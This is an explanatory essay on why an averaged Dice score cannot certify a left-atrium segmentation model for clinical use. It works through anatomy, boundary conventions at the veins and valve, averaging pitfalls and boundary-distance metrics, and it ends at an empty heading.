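# Whether an Aggregate Dice Score Can Certify a Clinical Segmentation Model: The Case of the Left Atrium

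## What does a segmentation model do, and where does the left atrium end?

Medical image segmentation means marking which parts of a scan belong to which organ. A person can trace the organ's outline by hand on one image after another, but this is slow, and two experts seldom trace exactly the same line. A segmentation model is a computer program, now usually a neural network, that produces the outline automatically. Developers mostly judge a model by its Dice coefficient, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much its outline overlaps with an expert's, and they report the average over a group of test patients.

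The left atrium, one of the heart's four chambers, is a hard case for segmentation. Most of its outline follows a wall of muscle, but the rest crosses open blood at the mitral valve and at the mouths of the veins from the lungs, where someone has to decide where the atrium stops.

### From scan to mask

A CT or MRI scan of the heart is a stack of slices, each a grid of brightness values. The slices together form a three-dimensional grid, and each cell is a voxel, the counterpart of a pixel. Voxels need not be cubes. Gunawardhana, Sands and colleagues (2026), in *Multicentre Bi-atrial Segmentation from LGE-MRI for Atrial Fibrillation*, trained a model on University of Utah scans whose voxels measure 0.625 mm along two axes and 2.5 mm along the third, so an outline on those scans is four times coarser in one direction than in the other two.

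A segmentation mask is the set of voxels that a model or a person assigns to a structure. The reference segmentation is the expert-made mask against which developers score the model's mask. Many papers call it the "ground truth", which overstates its standing, because the way it is made varies considerably. *A Global Benchmark of Algorithms for Segmenting Late Gadolinium-Enhanced Cardiac Magnetic Resonance* (Xiong, Xia and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 public challenge for which three medical experts labelled the left atrium slice by slice in 154 scans from 60 patients. All the patients had atrial fibrillation, a common disorder in which the atria beat fast and irregularly. The scans were all LGE-MRI (late gadolinium enhancement MRI), which uses a contrast agent to show scar and fibrosis. Gunawardhana's team had three observers agree on a consensus mask, which a senior expert then reviewed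 with special attention to the veins, the appendages and the valve planes. The team kept only one mask per scan, so its data cannot be used to measure how much the three observers would have differed working alone.

Written rules also shape a reference. In *The MYOSAIQ Challenge* (2026), a similar exercise for the left ventricle, one cardiac radiology expert annotated every scan and a second independently annotated the test scans. Both followed fixed procedures. One rule, which they could not have inferred from the images alone, was to count the papillary muscles (small muscles inside the ventricle) as part of the blood-filled cavity.

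A segmentation network has a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, it computes a probability for each possible label at every voxel of a scan. A loss function compares those probabilities with the reference segmentation, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. In the Utah case, this process is repeated across 80 training scans for up to 1,000 passes. Gunawardhana and colleagues use two stages. First, a network roughly locates the atria, and the program crops a box of 256 × 256 × 44 voxels around them. Then one network processes the box slice by slice, and another processes the whole volume at once. The program averages their probabilities and gives each voxel the label with the highest average: left or right cavity, left or right wall, or background.

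The network reproduces the edges that experts drew, without being given a definition of a valve or a vein. If the experts cut the veins short, a well-trained model will cut them short too, and will score well for doing so.

Developers test the finished model on scans not used in training and compare its masks with the references. On 20 such Utah scans, the best version of Gunawardhana's model reached an average Dice of 0.923 for the left atrial cavity. The team also reported two measures of the distance between surfaces. The organisers of the 2018 challenge provided 100 scans for training and 54 for testing, and ranked the 27 entrants by Dice alone, "for simplicity"; the winner scored 0.932. Many loss functions contain a version of Dice, so developers often train a model to optimise nearly the same measure they later use to test it. Xiong and colleagues found that the winning network scored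 2.1% higher with a Dice-based loss than with cross-entropy, a common alternative.

### The chamber and its openings

The left atrium is the rearmost chamber of the heart (*Anatomical Basis for the Cardiac Interventional Electrophysiologist*). Blood from the lungs enters it through the pulmonary veins and leaves through the mitral valve into the left ventricle, which pumps it around the body. *Left Atrial Anatomy Relevant to Catheter Ablation* (Sánchez-Quintana, López-Mínguez and colleagues, 2014) divides the chamber into a venous part that receives the veins, a vestibule that leads down to the valve, the appendage, and the septum shared with the right atrium. The body of the atrium lies between the venous part and the vestibule.

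The left atrium varies widely in size. *Normal reference intervals for left atrial volume and cardiac dimensions* (Alos, Oresve and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean of 94 mL on CT in 250 adults without heart disease. Atrial fibrillation is associated with larger atria: Sánchez-Quintana and colleagues give about 130 mL for patients whose episodes come and go and 160 mL for those with the persistent form. The atrial wall is thin. At the back, its mean thickness ranges from 6.5 mm near the valve to 2.2 mm where the veins join, and the 2.2 mm is less than the longest side of a Utah voxel.

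Textbooks draw four pulmonary veins, two on each side. Klimek-Piotrowska, Hołda and colleagues (2016), in *Normal distal pulmonary vein anatomy*, found that pattern in 92 of 130 hearts at autopsy. Another 25 hearts had an extra vein on the right, whose opening averaged 8.2 mm across and in one case measured barely 2 mm. In six hearts, the two left veins shared a single opening. None of these people had a history of atrial fibrillation, and the proportions may be quite different among those who do. The paper cites two imaging studies of patients undergoing treatment for it, in which only 30% and 47% had the standard four veins. A model for such patients must routinely handle extra and merged veins.

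The appendage is a small pouch at the side of the chamber, but over 90% of clots in patients with atrial fibrillation form there, according to *Anatomy of the atria* (Barbero and Ho, 2017), and a clot that breaks loose can cause a stroke. Cardiologists sort appendages by shape into chicken wings, cactuses, windsocks and cauliflowers, but not very consistently. *A public cardiac CT dataset featuring the left atrial appendage* (Hansen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which three annotators agreed on the category in only 29% of cases.

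### Where the wall stops

Along the wall, the edge of the cavity is a physical boundary between muscle and blood. A poor scan may blur it and experts may misplace it, but a sharper scan would help show where it is.

Better resolution does not help in the same way at the veins. Klimek-Piotrowska and colleagues describe a smooth transition without pronounced folds at the ostium, the opening where a pulmonary vein joins the atrium, and no boundary between the two linings even under the microscope. The muscle does not mark the boundary either, because atrial muscle extends over the veins in sleeves, which the same team could see in all 130 hearts. Some veins also widen like a funnel as they reach the atrium, so no single point marks the change from vein to atrium.

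So each protocol has its own rule. The software in *Evaluation of an open-source pipeline to create patient-specific left atrial models* follows each vein towards the centre of the atrium, places the ostium at the inflection point of the vein's radius, and marks it with a disk that the user can move. Alos and colleagues had readers exclude the veins by hand. *New Radiomic Markers of Pulmonary Vein Morphology Associated With Post-Ablation Recurrence* kept up to 2 cm of each vein. If the four veins are treated as straight tubes with the mean diameters from the autopsy hearts, 2 cm of each adds about 12 mL in total. Two masks could therefore differ by an eighth of the 94 mL that Alos's team measured without veins, with neither containing a mistake.

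The mitral valve has an anatomical ring, the annulus, from which its leaflets hang. Barbero and Ho place the end of the atrium at the plane of fibrous and fatty tissue there. But the annulus marks only the edge of that boundary. A person or program has to define the surface across it, called the mitral valve plane, because the leaflets move with every heartbeat and don't provide a fixed surface. The ultrasound protocol in *Comparison of non-triggered magnetic resonance imaging and echocardiography* stops at the annulus and excludes the space between it and the leaflets. In *Association of left atrial volume index and all-cause mortality*, an MRI study, the readers drew a straight line from one side of the annulus to the other. Baptiste, Rodero and colleagues (2025), in *Regional heterogeneity in left atrial stiffness impacts passive deformation*, cropped the chamber at the valve with a sphere,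 which gives it a curved end rather than the flat end used in the other two studies.

The sources do not quite agree on the appendage. Barbero and Ho, who work from dissected hearts, describe it as the only part of the atrium with a fairly well-defined opening. Hansen and colleagues, who work from CT, call that opening, the ostium, ambiguous and write that no physical boundary separates atrium, veins and appendage. Both are probably right about their own material, because a ridge that an anatomist can see in an opened heart may leave little trace in a scan where bright, contrast-filled blood runs straight through. When Hansen's team compared their model with a trained reader's masks on ten scans, the largest deviations were around the ostium. Studies also differ on whether to include the appendage in atrial volume. *Reference ranges ("normal values") for cardiovascular magnetic resonance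 (CMR)* noted in 2020 that many had included it, but that leaving it out was becoming more common.

*Benchmark for Algorithms Segmenting the Left Atrium*, which reports a challenge held in 2013, lists the mitral plane, the end points of the veins and the appendage as inconsistently defined regions. Before scoring, the organisers standardised these regions in both the reference masks and the entrants' masks to limit their effect on the results. Without such a step, the overlap score is the same whether a mismatch at an opening comes from a model error or a different convention.

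### What clinicians and researchers do with the mask

The simplest use of the mask is to measure the atrium's volume. Software multiplies the number of voxels in the mask by the volume of one voxel. Cardiologists look for a large volume because an enlarged left atrium predicts worse outcomes in most heart diseases. The measurement depends on the whole boundary, including the valve plane and the ostia, where the boundary cuts through continuous blood.

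Ablation planning depends on a more local region, the openings of the pulmonary veins (the ostia) and the strip of wall beside them. In pulmonary vein isolation, the standard catheter treatment for atrial fibrillation, a cardiologist scars the tissue around the ostia to block the signals that trigger the arrhythmia. *Medical Image Analysis on Left Atrial LGE MRI for Atrial Fibrillation Studies* (Li, Zimmer and colleagues, 2022) describes the scan's picture of the veins as a "road-map" for the procedure, and the diameter of each ostium influences the choice of catheter size. Operators used to burn around the ostia themselves but later moved towards the atrial tissue at the junction, partly because many triggers are there and partly because burning can narrow a vein. The strip of wall includes the ridge between the left veins and the appendage, which in most patients is under 5 mm wide at its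 narrowest.

Fibrosis mapping measures fibrotic tissue in the atrial wall, which appears bright on LGE-MRI. Li and colleagues reproduce a grading scheme that runs from 5% fibrosis or less, with no recurrence of atrial fibrillation after treatment, to 35% or more, with recurrence in 56% of patients. The software uses the mask to locate the wall, so the result depends on the wall's position to within a millimetre or two. It also depends on which structures are cut from the mask, because this determines how much surface the software examines. The method in *Atrial Scar Quantification via Multi-scale CNN in the Graph-cuts Framework* (2019) uses a surface that excludes the mitral valve, and the stroke study protocol *Atrial CARdiac Magnetic resonance imaging in patients with embolic stroke* removes the veins and the appendage too.

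For some patients who cannot take blood thinners long-term, a cardiologist may close off the appendage with an implant. The implant has to fit the appendage's ostium and the neck just behind it, known as the landing zone, so those few square centimetres are the part of the boundary that matters for this procedure. The fit is already difficult because most ostia are oval, and Barbero and Ho describe the catheter-delivered devices as round.

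Researchers also build computer simulations from atrial masks. Baptiste and colleagues modeled ten patients' atria to study how stiffness affects the way the wall stretches. They cropped the veins and the appendage, put rings around the cut edges to serve as the model's boundaries with its surroundings, and closed the holes with surfaces so they could compute the chamber's volume as it moved. Such a simulation depends on the wall's shape and thickness and on the rims of the cuts, because the motion of the valve ring in the patient's scan drives the model.

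### What it means to certify a model

Certifying a segmentation model means stating, based on a test, that it is fit for a named clinical use. A developer can certify a model, and so can a hospital that wants to know whether the software suits its own patients. A regulator's clearance, by contrast, is legal permission to market a device for a stated purpose, granted under the regulator's own rules of evidence. A product may be cleared before a particular hospital has any grounds to call it fit for planning ablations there.

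The named use matters in that definition. A mask good enough to tell an enlarged atrium from a normal one may still be useless for choosing an appendage implant, which depends mostly on the ostium, because a misplaced ostium matters little when judging enlargement. Yet developers most often offer the same evidence for each use, an average Dice above 0.9 on a few dozen test scans. Can that average show that a model is fit for any of these uses?

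## What does Dice measure, and what does averaging hide?

A Dice score doesn't show where a segmentation is wrong. Averaging the scores over patients also hides which patient an error belongs to, and developers often average over several organs too, which hides the organ. Both losses matter for the left atrium, where the valve plane and the vein openings account for little of the volume.

### The formula and how it spread

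The Dice coefficient comes from ecology. In 1945 the American ecologist Lee Raymond Dice wanted a number for how often two species turn up in the same places. The Danish botanist Thorvald Sørensen arrived at the same formula independently in 1948, while comparing the vegetation of different plots. By the 1990s researchers were applying it to brain MRI. There, the two sets are the voxels of the model's mask, A, and those of the reference segmentation, B:

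Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| and |B| are the numbers of voxels in each mask, and |A ∩ B| is the number they share. The numerator is doubled because the denominator counts every shared voxel twice. Taha and Hanbury (2015), in *Metrics for evaluating 3D medical image segmentation*, also write Dice in terms of errors, as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of shared voxels, FP the number that only the model marked, and FN the number that only the expert marked. Neither formula includes a voxel's position.

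Many papers report intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, which is TP / (TP + FP + FN). It carries the same information, because IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice). A Dice of 0.90 is an IoU of 0.82, and a mask that does better on one does better on the other. Taha and Hanbury conclude that there is no point in reporting both. (They also remark that IoU is the larger of the two, but their own conversion formula shows the reverse.)

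*Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 150 competitions held up to the end of 2016 and found that 92% of their 383 segmentation tasks used Dice. Dice is still frequently used, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Dice is useful because it is simple to compute, has no settings to choose and always lies between 0 and 1. It also does not count correctly labelled background, which usually makes up most of the scan. The box that Gunawardhana's program crops around the atria covers about 2.8 litres, so a 100 mL left atrium fills less than 4% of it. A program that labelled the whole box as background would get more than 96% of the voxels right, but its Dice would be 0. Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025) point out this zero score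 in *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*.

People also use Dice partly out of habit. *Multi-Center Fetal Brain Tissue Annotation (FeTA) Challenge 2022 Results* reports that the organisers chose Dice because it was the most popular segmentation metric, though they added measures of volume and surface distance. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) asked the organisers of 138 competitions why they had picked their metrics, and in 24% of cases the answer was common practice.

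### Why a millimetre costs a small structure more

Suppose the model's mask lies entirely inside the reference and misses a fraction f of it. The shared volume is then 1 − f of the reference, and the formula becomes:

Dice = 2(1 − f) / (2 − f)

For small f, Dice is roughly 1 − f/2, so missing a tenth of an organ lowers it by about 0.05. If the model draws the whole surface slightly too far in, by a distance t, the missing layer has a volume of about t times the surface area, so f is about t times the surface-to-volume ratio. For a sphere that ratio is 3 divided by the radius, so the same error removes a larger fraction of a smaller sphere. A 1 mm inward error removes 10% of a 100 mL sphere, giving a Dice of 0.947, but 21% of a 10 mL sphere, giving 0.884.

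The same happens with real organs. In *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient*, Häntze, Buser and colleagues (2025) started with expert masks of 40 structures in MRI scans of 50 people, then grew and shrank all but the two thigh bone masks by 1 mm. The average Dice between the altered and original masks was 0.97 for the liver and lungs, 0.96 for the heart and 0.72 for the right adrenal gland. Shape affects the score as well as size. The heart and the colon had nearly the same volume in this group, but the colon, which is long and folded, scored 0.92. With a 3 mm error, the range widened to 0.35–0.92.

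Häntze's team compared these figures with scores that another group had published for a real model on the same population. The real model scored 0.97 on the liver, 0.95 on the spleen and 0.87 on the pancreas, and the simulated 1 mm error gave 0.97, 0.94 and 0.89. This similarity suggests that much of the difference between organs in published tables comes from their size and shape, and that a 0.97 for the liver doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate segmentation than a 0.89 for the pancreas. It doesn't prove that the real model was off by 1 mm everywhere, since many patterns of error give the same Dice.

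Comparing Dice between groups of patients requires the same caution. Women's organs are smaller on average, and in Häntze's simulation their small structures scored about 0.03 lower than men's for an identical error. Atrial size varies even more. If the atrium is modeled as a sphere, a 1 mm inward error gives a Dice of 0.946 at 94 mL (the mean in Alos's healthy adults) and 0.955 at 160 mL (the figure for persistent atrial fibrillation). A test set of patients with advanced disease would therefore score about 0.01 higher than a healthy one, even if the model traced the wall equally accurately in both.

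Dice scores are hard to interpret for very small structures. *Continuous Dice Coefficient* (2019) reports 0.66 for the subthalamic nucleus, a deep brain structure of about 4 × 6 × 8 mm. A block of that size contains 192 voxels of 1 mm, 144 of them on the surface, so a small shift of the boundary could change up to three quarters of the voxels. *Inter-observer variability in breast segmentation*, an MRI study, rejected ordinary Dice as inappropriate, partly because its tissues differed in volume by orders of magnitude.

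Häntze and colleagues stress that this is not a flaw in the calculation, since one millimetre is a larger share of a small organ than of a large one. It becomes a problem when the clinical question is about a distance in millimetres.

### Three errors in one atrium

Suppose three models segment a left atrium with a 100 mL reference mask, and each makes one mistake. Each model's mask lies inside the reference, so the shared volume is the volume of the model's mask.

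One model draws the whole boundary 1 mm too far in. If we treat the atrium as a 100 mL sphere, its radius is 28.8 mm and the radius of the model's mask is 27.8 mm. The mask's volume is 100 × (27.8 / 28.8)³, or about 89.9 mL, so Dice is 2 × 89.9 / (100 + 89.9) = 0.947.

Another model traces the wall perfectly but puts the mitral valve plane 5 mm too far into the atrium. The valve opening has an area of 10 cm², so the mask misses a slab of 10 cm² × 0.5 cm = 5 mL and contains 95 of the atrium's 100 mL. Dice is 2 × 95 / (100 + 95) = 0.974.

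The last model leaves out the stub of one pulmonary vein, a cylinder 15 mm wide and 10 mm long. Its volume is π × 0.75² × 1.0, or about 1.8 mL, which leaves 98.2 mL. Dice is 2 × 98.2 / (100 + 98.2) = 0.991.

The table adds two combinations of these errors.

| Error in a 100 mL atrium | Volume missing | Dice | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole boundary 1 mm too far in | 10.1 mL | 0.947 | 0.899 |
| Valve plane 5 mm too far in | 5.0 mL | 0.974 | 0.950 |
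| One vein stub missing | 1.8 mL | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| All four vein stubs missing | 7.1 mL | 0.963 | 0.929 |
| All four stubs missing and valve plane 5 mm too far in | 12.1 mL | 0.936 | 0.879 |

Among the masks with a single error, the one that is never more than 1 mm from the reference has the lowest Dice score, although 1 mm is less than half the long side of a voxel in the Utah scans. The highest score belongs to the mask missing a vein, whose surface is up to about 10 mm from the reference. A model that left out all four veins would still score higher than the one with the 1 mm error.

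The model in the last row, with a perfect wall, no vein stubs and a badly placed valve plane, would score 0.936 on this atrium, slightly above the 0.932 that won the 2018 challenge. This does not imply that the winning network made those errors. Ordinary small errors along the wall could account for its whole shortfall from a perfect score, and we cannot distinguish the two cases from the score alone.

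Dice depends slightly on the direction of an error. A boundary 1 mm too far out gives 0.949, compared with 0.947 for one 1 mm too far in. A valve plane 5 mm too far towards the ventricle gives 0.976, rather than the 0.974 it gives when it is 5 mm too far towards the atrium. Reinke and colleagues list this asymmetry as a pitfall when drawing too much and drawing too little have different consequences.

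### Averaging over slices and structures

As Wang (2026) shows in *Whole-Slice Misses Escape Round-Trip Filtering and Volumetric Dice*, the Dice score of a whole organ is already a weighted mean of the Dice scores of its slices, with each slice weighted by its share of the two masks' combined area. A slice that cuts only through the mouth of a vein contributes little area, so its score has little effect on the whole-organ score.

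Wang tested what this can conceal, using a model that segments abdominal organs slice by slice. In 36 of 120 patients, the model missed at least 30% of the spleen on CT. Of the missing spleen voxels, 71.8% lay on slices where the model had found less than a tenth of the organ. Dice would have been the same if the missing volume had been spread thinly across every slice. On average, the whole-organ score was 0.108 higher than the plain mean of the slice scores. Wang studied one family of models, which performed unusually poorly on this data, so the failure rate is weak evidence about atrial models, but the algebra holds for any organ.

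When a model segments several structures, its Dice score depends on how developers combine them. Suppose a 10 mL appendage is attached to the 100 mL atrium, and a model gets the atrium exactly right but misses the appendage. Scoring the two as a single structure gives a Dice of 2 × 100 / (110 + 100) = 0.952. Scoring each separately and taking the mean gives (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50. Reinke and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a large structure that dominates three small ones. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021), an illustrated catalogue of such problems, recommends looking at the averages for small and large structures separately.

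A mean over separately scored structures can also hide a decline in one organ when others improve. Guijt and colleagues gave this as a reason to test their method on a single region instead of averaging over four pelvic organs. In Wang's experiment, after the model had trained further on its own output, its mean Dice over four organs rose by 0.009, but the spleen's Dice fell by 0.015 and the number of slices with a lost spleen grew from 773 to 941.

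### Averaging over patients

Suppose a developer tests an atrial model on 100 patients. In 95 of them it makes the 5 mm valve error and scores 0.974. In the other five it goes badly wrong and scores 0.50. The mean is:

(95 × 0.974 + 5 × 0.50) / 100 = 0.950

If the failed masks lie inside their references, a Dice of 0.50 means that two thirds of the atrium is missing, and the software would report 33 mL for a 100 mL chamber. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) counts any Dice below 0.50 as a failure. Another model that scored 0.950 on every patient would have the same mean and no failures.

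The median hides the failures more than the mean does, because it is 0.974 here and would stay there if the five failures scored zero. The standard deviation is more useful because it distinguishes the two models, at about 0.10 for the one with failures and 0 for the uniform one. Reinke and colleagues note that papers commonly omit it, and that a box plot can also hide a cluster of bad cases unless the individual scores are drawn on top.

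Listing the bad cases is better still, and not difficult. *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026), which outlines skin lesions in photographs, reports that 477 of 519 images scored above 0.90, 514 scored above 0.80 and one scored below 0.50. It also shows the four worst cases, which scored from 0.25 to 0.78, and describes what went wrong, such as poor contrast between lesion and skin. A reader learns far more from this than from a mean. However, a test on only 20 scans could easily miss a failure that affects one patient in 20.

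Developers should also make clear whether they are averaging over scans or patients. The 2018 atrial challenge had 154 scans from 60 patients. A mean over scans gives more weight to patients who were scanned more often, and Reinke and colleagues show how a single patient who is easy to segment and often scanned can raise it.

Some evaluations pool the voxels of all patients into one calculation instead of scoring each patient separately. *Overview of the Head and Neck Tumor Segmentation* (2024), a competition report, adds up the shared volumes of all its test patients, doubles the total and divides by the summed volumes of all the masks. For the 100 atrial patients above, pooling gives 0.958 instead of 0.950 because the failed masks are small and add less to the sums than the good ones do. Pooling also makes it impossible to recover any patient's score. When Reinke's team wrote, pooling was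 the default in TorchMetrics, a popular software library, so a developer could report a pooled score without choosing to.

### Empty masks and missing results

The competition organisers had a reason to pool. Some of their patients had no visible tumour of a given type, so the reference was empty. For such a patient, Dice is 0 if the model marks even one voxel, and undefined (0 / 0) if it correctly marks nothing, so someone has to choose a value for that case.

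Papers differ in how they handle cases with empty masks. *Comparative Analysis of nnUNet and MedNeXt for Head and Neck Tumor Segmentation* (2024) assigns a score of 1 when both masks are empty. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026) drops those cases from the mean. *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024) argues for leaving out every case with an empty reference, because such cases test whether a model can detect a structure, not how well it outlines one.

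Every patient has a left atrium, so the problem seldom arises for the chamber as a whole, but it does arise for parts of it. In Klimek-Piotrowska's autopsies, 25 of 130 hearts had an extra pulmonary vein on the right. Suppose a developer scores that vein as a separate structure in 130 patients, 25 of whom have it, and the model never labels it. The mean Dice is 0.81 if the 105 correct blanks count as 1, and 0 if they are dropped. *MeshMetrics* (2025), a software package for distance-based measures, warns about this kind of saturation and suggests reporting the empty cases separately.

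When the structure is present and the model returns an empty mask, the model has failed, but the mean Dice reflects this only if the case is included. If the five failures among the 100 atrial patients had produced no mask at all, counting them as 0 would give a mean of 0.925, and excluding them as technical errors would give 0.974. Only 18% of the competition tasks that Maier-Hein and colleagues reviewed reported how they handled missing results.

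Excluding images with empty masks can remove most of the failures. The polyp study tested a model on 1,223 images, and its published rates imply that the model failed on about 236 of them, or 19%. In 177 of those failures, the model returned an empty mask. Excluding them leaves 1,046 images and a failure rate under 6%.

Automatic checks can have the same gap. The pipeline that Wang audited filters its own masks. It generates an image from each mask, segments that image and measures the Dice between the two masks, but skips any organ absent from the original mask. The spleen was completely absent in 702 of the 773 lost slices, so the filter never scored it there and passed 91% of those slices, about the same share as for sound slices.

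### What Dice is good for

A high Dice is evidence that the total volume of a large organ is about right. The overlap between two masks cannot be larger than the smaller mask, so a given Dice limits how far their volumes can differ. *An automatic multi-tissue human fetal brain segmentation benchmark* defines volume similarity as 1 minus the difference between two volumes divided by their sum. It follows from the two formulas that Dice can never exceed volume similarity. So if a patient's reference volume is 100 mL and the Dice is 0.95, the model's volume must lie between about 90.5 and 110.5 mL. High volume similarity does not guarantee a high Dice, because two masks can have equal volumes without overlapping. The limit applies only to an individual patient's score, so a mean of 0.95 is compatible with the five patients whose atria shrank to a third.

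*MS-DKC* (2026), which mostly criticizes relying on overlap, accepts that Dice represents coarse performance reasonably well for large organs and smooth compartments. *CerebNet*, a program for segmenting the cerebellum, uses Dice as a compromise between measuring volume and measuring shape, alongside a separate metric for each. Both views seem fair for the body of the atrium, where the wall makes up most of the boundary.

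Dice also works fairly well for comparing models on the same scans. The organ sizes and reference masks are the same for every model, so the effects of size and convention largely cancel out. Maier-Hein and colleagues tested how stable such comparisons are by repeatedly resampling the test cases of 56 segmentation tasks from 2015. The winner stayed first in every resample in 21% of tasks with Dice, 11% with the Hausdorff distance (the largest gap between two surfaces), and 9% with its 95th-percentile version. Changing the expert who drew the reference altered the ranking in 15% of comparisons with Dice, against 46% and 62% with the two distances, though there were only 13 comparisons.

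A winner that keeps first place in a fifth of tasks is still not very secure. Maier-Hein's team found that rankings were more stable with the mean than with the median, so the mean is a sensible choice for a competition even though it can hide failures. A ranking also does not show how far apart the scores are. Reinke and colleagues give the example of two algorithms scoring 0.9543 and 0.9542, which would rank first and second although the difference has no biomedical relevance.

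## Do boundary distances repair the fault?

The Dice score hardly changes when the valve plane is 5 mm out of place. The simplest remedy is to measure the displacement with a boundary metric, which is calculated from the distances between the surfaces of the two masks. For some atrial errors, boundary metrics are far more informative than Dice. But they differ in which error they score as worst, and two programs can give very different values of the same metric for the same pair of masks.

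### How the distances work

For each point a on the surface of the model's mask, A, a program measures the distance d(a, B) to the nearest point on the surface of the reference, B. This distance is zero where the surfaces coincide. The program then measures d(b, A), the distance from each point b on B's surface to the nearest point on A's. Both directions are necessary because when a model leaves out a vein, nearly all of the model's surface still lies on the reference's, and the large distances appear only in the measurements from the reference.

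The Hausdorff distance (HD), named after the mathematician Felix Hausdorff, who introduced it in 1914, is the largest of all these distances:

HD = max( largest d(a, B), largest d(b, A) )

An HD of 3 mm means that no point on either surface is more than 3 mm from the other surface. It does not show whether one point is 3 mm off or half the atrium is.

HD95 replaces the largest distance in each direction with the 95th percentile, the distance that 95% of the surface does not exceed:

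HD95 = max( 95th percentile of d(a, B), 95th percentile of d(b, A) )

The worst 5% of each surface therefore has no effect on HD95, however bad it is.

The average surface distance is the mean over both surfaces:

Average surface distance = (sum of all d(a, B) + sum of all d(b, A)) / (number of points on both surfaces)

Some papers instead take the mean in each direction and then average the two means. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* explains that they do this because a much larger surface has much more influence on the pooled result.

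The normalised surface distance (NSD), or surface Dice, is the share of the two surfaces that lies within a chosen tolerance, τ, of the other:

NSD = (area of A's surface within τ of B + area of B's surface within τ of A) / (total area of both surfaces)

It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. All errors beyond the tolerance τ count equally, so when τ is 2 mm, a point 3 mm away counts the same as one 30 mm away.

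Two other measures are closer to overlap than to distance. Boundary intersection over union (Boundary IoU) keeps only a layer of chosen thickness just inside each surface, and divides the volume the two layers share by the volume they cover together. Centreline Dice is for branching tubes such as blood vessels. Each mask is thinned to a skeleton of lines, and the score is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's skeleton that lies inside the reference mask and the share of the reference skeleton that lies inside the model's mask.

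None of these measures shows the direction of an error. A valve plane placed 5 mm too far into the atrium gives the same HD as one placed 5 mm too far into the ventricle, although the first makes the atrium look smaller and the second makes it look larger.

### The atrial errors in millimetres

The catalogue by Reinke and colleagues, for which 62 experts identified 37 sources of trouble with image-analysis metrics, supports adding a boundary metric to Dice. One of its drawings shows two predictions that have exactly the same Dice but follow the edge of a structure very differently. Reinke and colleagues also note that Hausdorff distance (HD) can rank models in a different order from Dice, so reporting both adds information.

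The errors in the 100 mL atrium show how much it adds. A sphere of that volume has a surface of about 104 cm², and the valve opening takes up 10 cm² of it. The stub of the missing vein has a side wall of 4.7 cm² and an end of 1.8 cm². Treating the rest of the surface as perfect gives these values:

| Error in a 100 mL atrium | Dice | HD | HD95 | Average surface distance | NSD at 2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
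| Whole boundary 1 mm too far in | 0.947 | 1 mm | 1 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.00 |
| Valve plane 5 mm too far in | 0.974 | 5 mm | 5 mm | 0.5 mm | 0.90 |
| One vein stub missing | 0.991 | 10 mm | 2 mm | 0.2 mm | 0.97 |
| All four vein stubs missing | 0.963 | 10 mm | 10 mm | 0.8 mm | 0.88 |

HD ranks the single errors in exactly the reverse order of Dice. The missing vein has the best Dice and the worst HD. HD's ranking is more useful for someone planning an ablation around the vein openings. However, HD is 10 mm whether one vein is missing or all four are.

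The average surface distance ranks the errors in the same order as Dice, because the mean distance multiplied by the surface area is roughly the volume between the two surfaces, and that volume lowers Dice. Reporting both for the same atria therefore gives much the same information twice, although millimetres are easier to interpret. A 1 mm error also stays 1 mm in a larger atrium, where Dice would rise.

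NSD at 2 mm does not penalize the 1 mm error, and it gives the valve error a lower score than the missing vein because the valve plane covers more surface. The valve error scores 0.90 because about 21 cm² of the two surfaces' combined 203 cm², or about a tenth, is more than 2 mm from the other surface. That area includes the reference's whole valve plane, most of the model's, and a strip of wall between them.

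HD95 is the least predictable of the four. The vein stub makes up 6% of the reference's surface, slightly more than the 5% that HD95 discards. That 5%, or 5.4 cm², covers the end of the stub and all but the first 2.3 mm of its side wall, so HD95 is 2.3 mm although the error reaches 10 mm. A slightly smaller vein would fall entirely within the discarded 5%. If a model missed a 10 mm stub of an extra right-sided vein 8.2 mm in diameter, the average in Klimek-Piotrowska's autopsies, HD95 would be 0 and Dice 0.997, but HD would be 10 mm.

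HD95 also depends on the size of the atrium. In a 160 mL chamber, typical of persistent atrial fibrillation, the original 15 mm vein makes up only about 4% of the surface, so HD95 is 0 even when that vein is missing. A model could therefore get a better HD95 on patients with more advanced disease without finding any more veins.

Boundary IoU with a 2 mm layer gives roughly 0.33 for the 1 mm error, 0.80 for the valve and 0.94 for the vein. These scores are much more spread out than the Dice scores but in the same order, so for this atrium Boundary IoU mostly magnifies the differences Dice already showed. Centreline Dice would behave differently, because moving the whole boundary in by 1 mm would barely affect the skeleton, whereas leaving out a vein would put one of the skeleton's branches outside the model's mask. But the score depends on the algorithm used to extract the skeleton, and *MeshMetrics*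 omits centreline Dice because no robust algorithm was available. The body of the atrium is also not a tube, so its skeleton has little anatomical meaning.

### A hollow atrium with a near-perfect surface

Boundary metrics can fail where Dice works well. Suppose a model labels only the outermost 2 mm of the 100 mL atrium. Its mask contains 19 mL, and Dice is 0.33. But the mask's inner surface is only 2 mm from the true surface, so HD is 2 mm, NSD at 2 mm is 1.00 and the average surface distance is 0.6 mm. Boundary IoU with a 2 mm layer is also 1.00, because the mask is exactly the layer the metric uses.

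Reinke and colleagues include this among their pitfalls and describe boundary metrics in general as insensitive to holes. In their drawings, a mask with a hole has an NSD of 1.0 and one with a spotted interior has 0.9, although both are missing much of the volume. Their general description is a little too strong, because the wall of a hole is also a surface. If the program includes it, even a small hole at the centre of the atrium gives an HD of nearly 29 mm. HD95 and NSD would hardly change, because the hole's wall is a small part of the total surface.

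A network is unlikely to produce a hollow atrium often, but the example is a good reason to keep Dice or a volume measurement alongside any boundary metric, especially if the software will report the atrium's volume.

### One metric, several values

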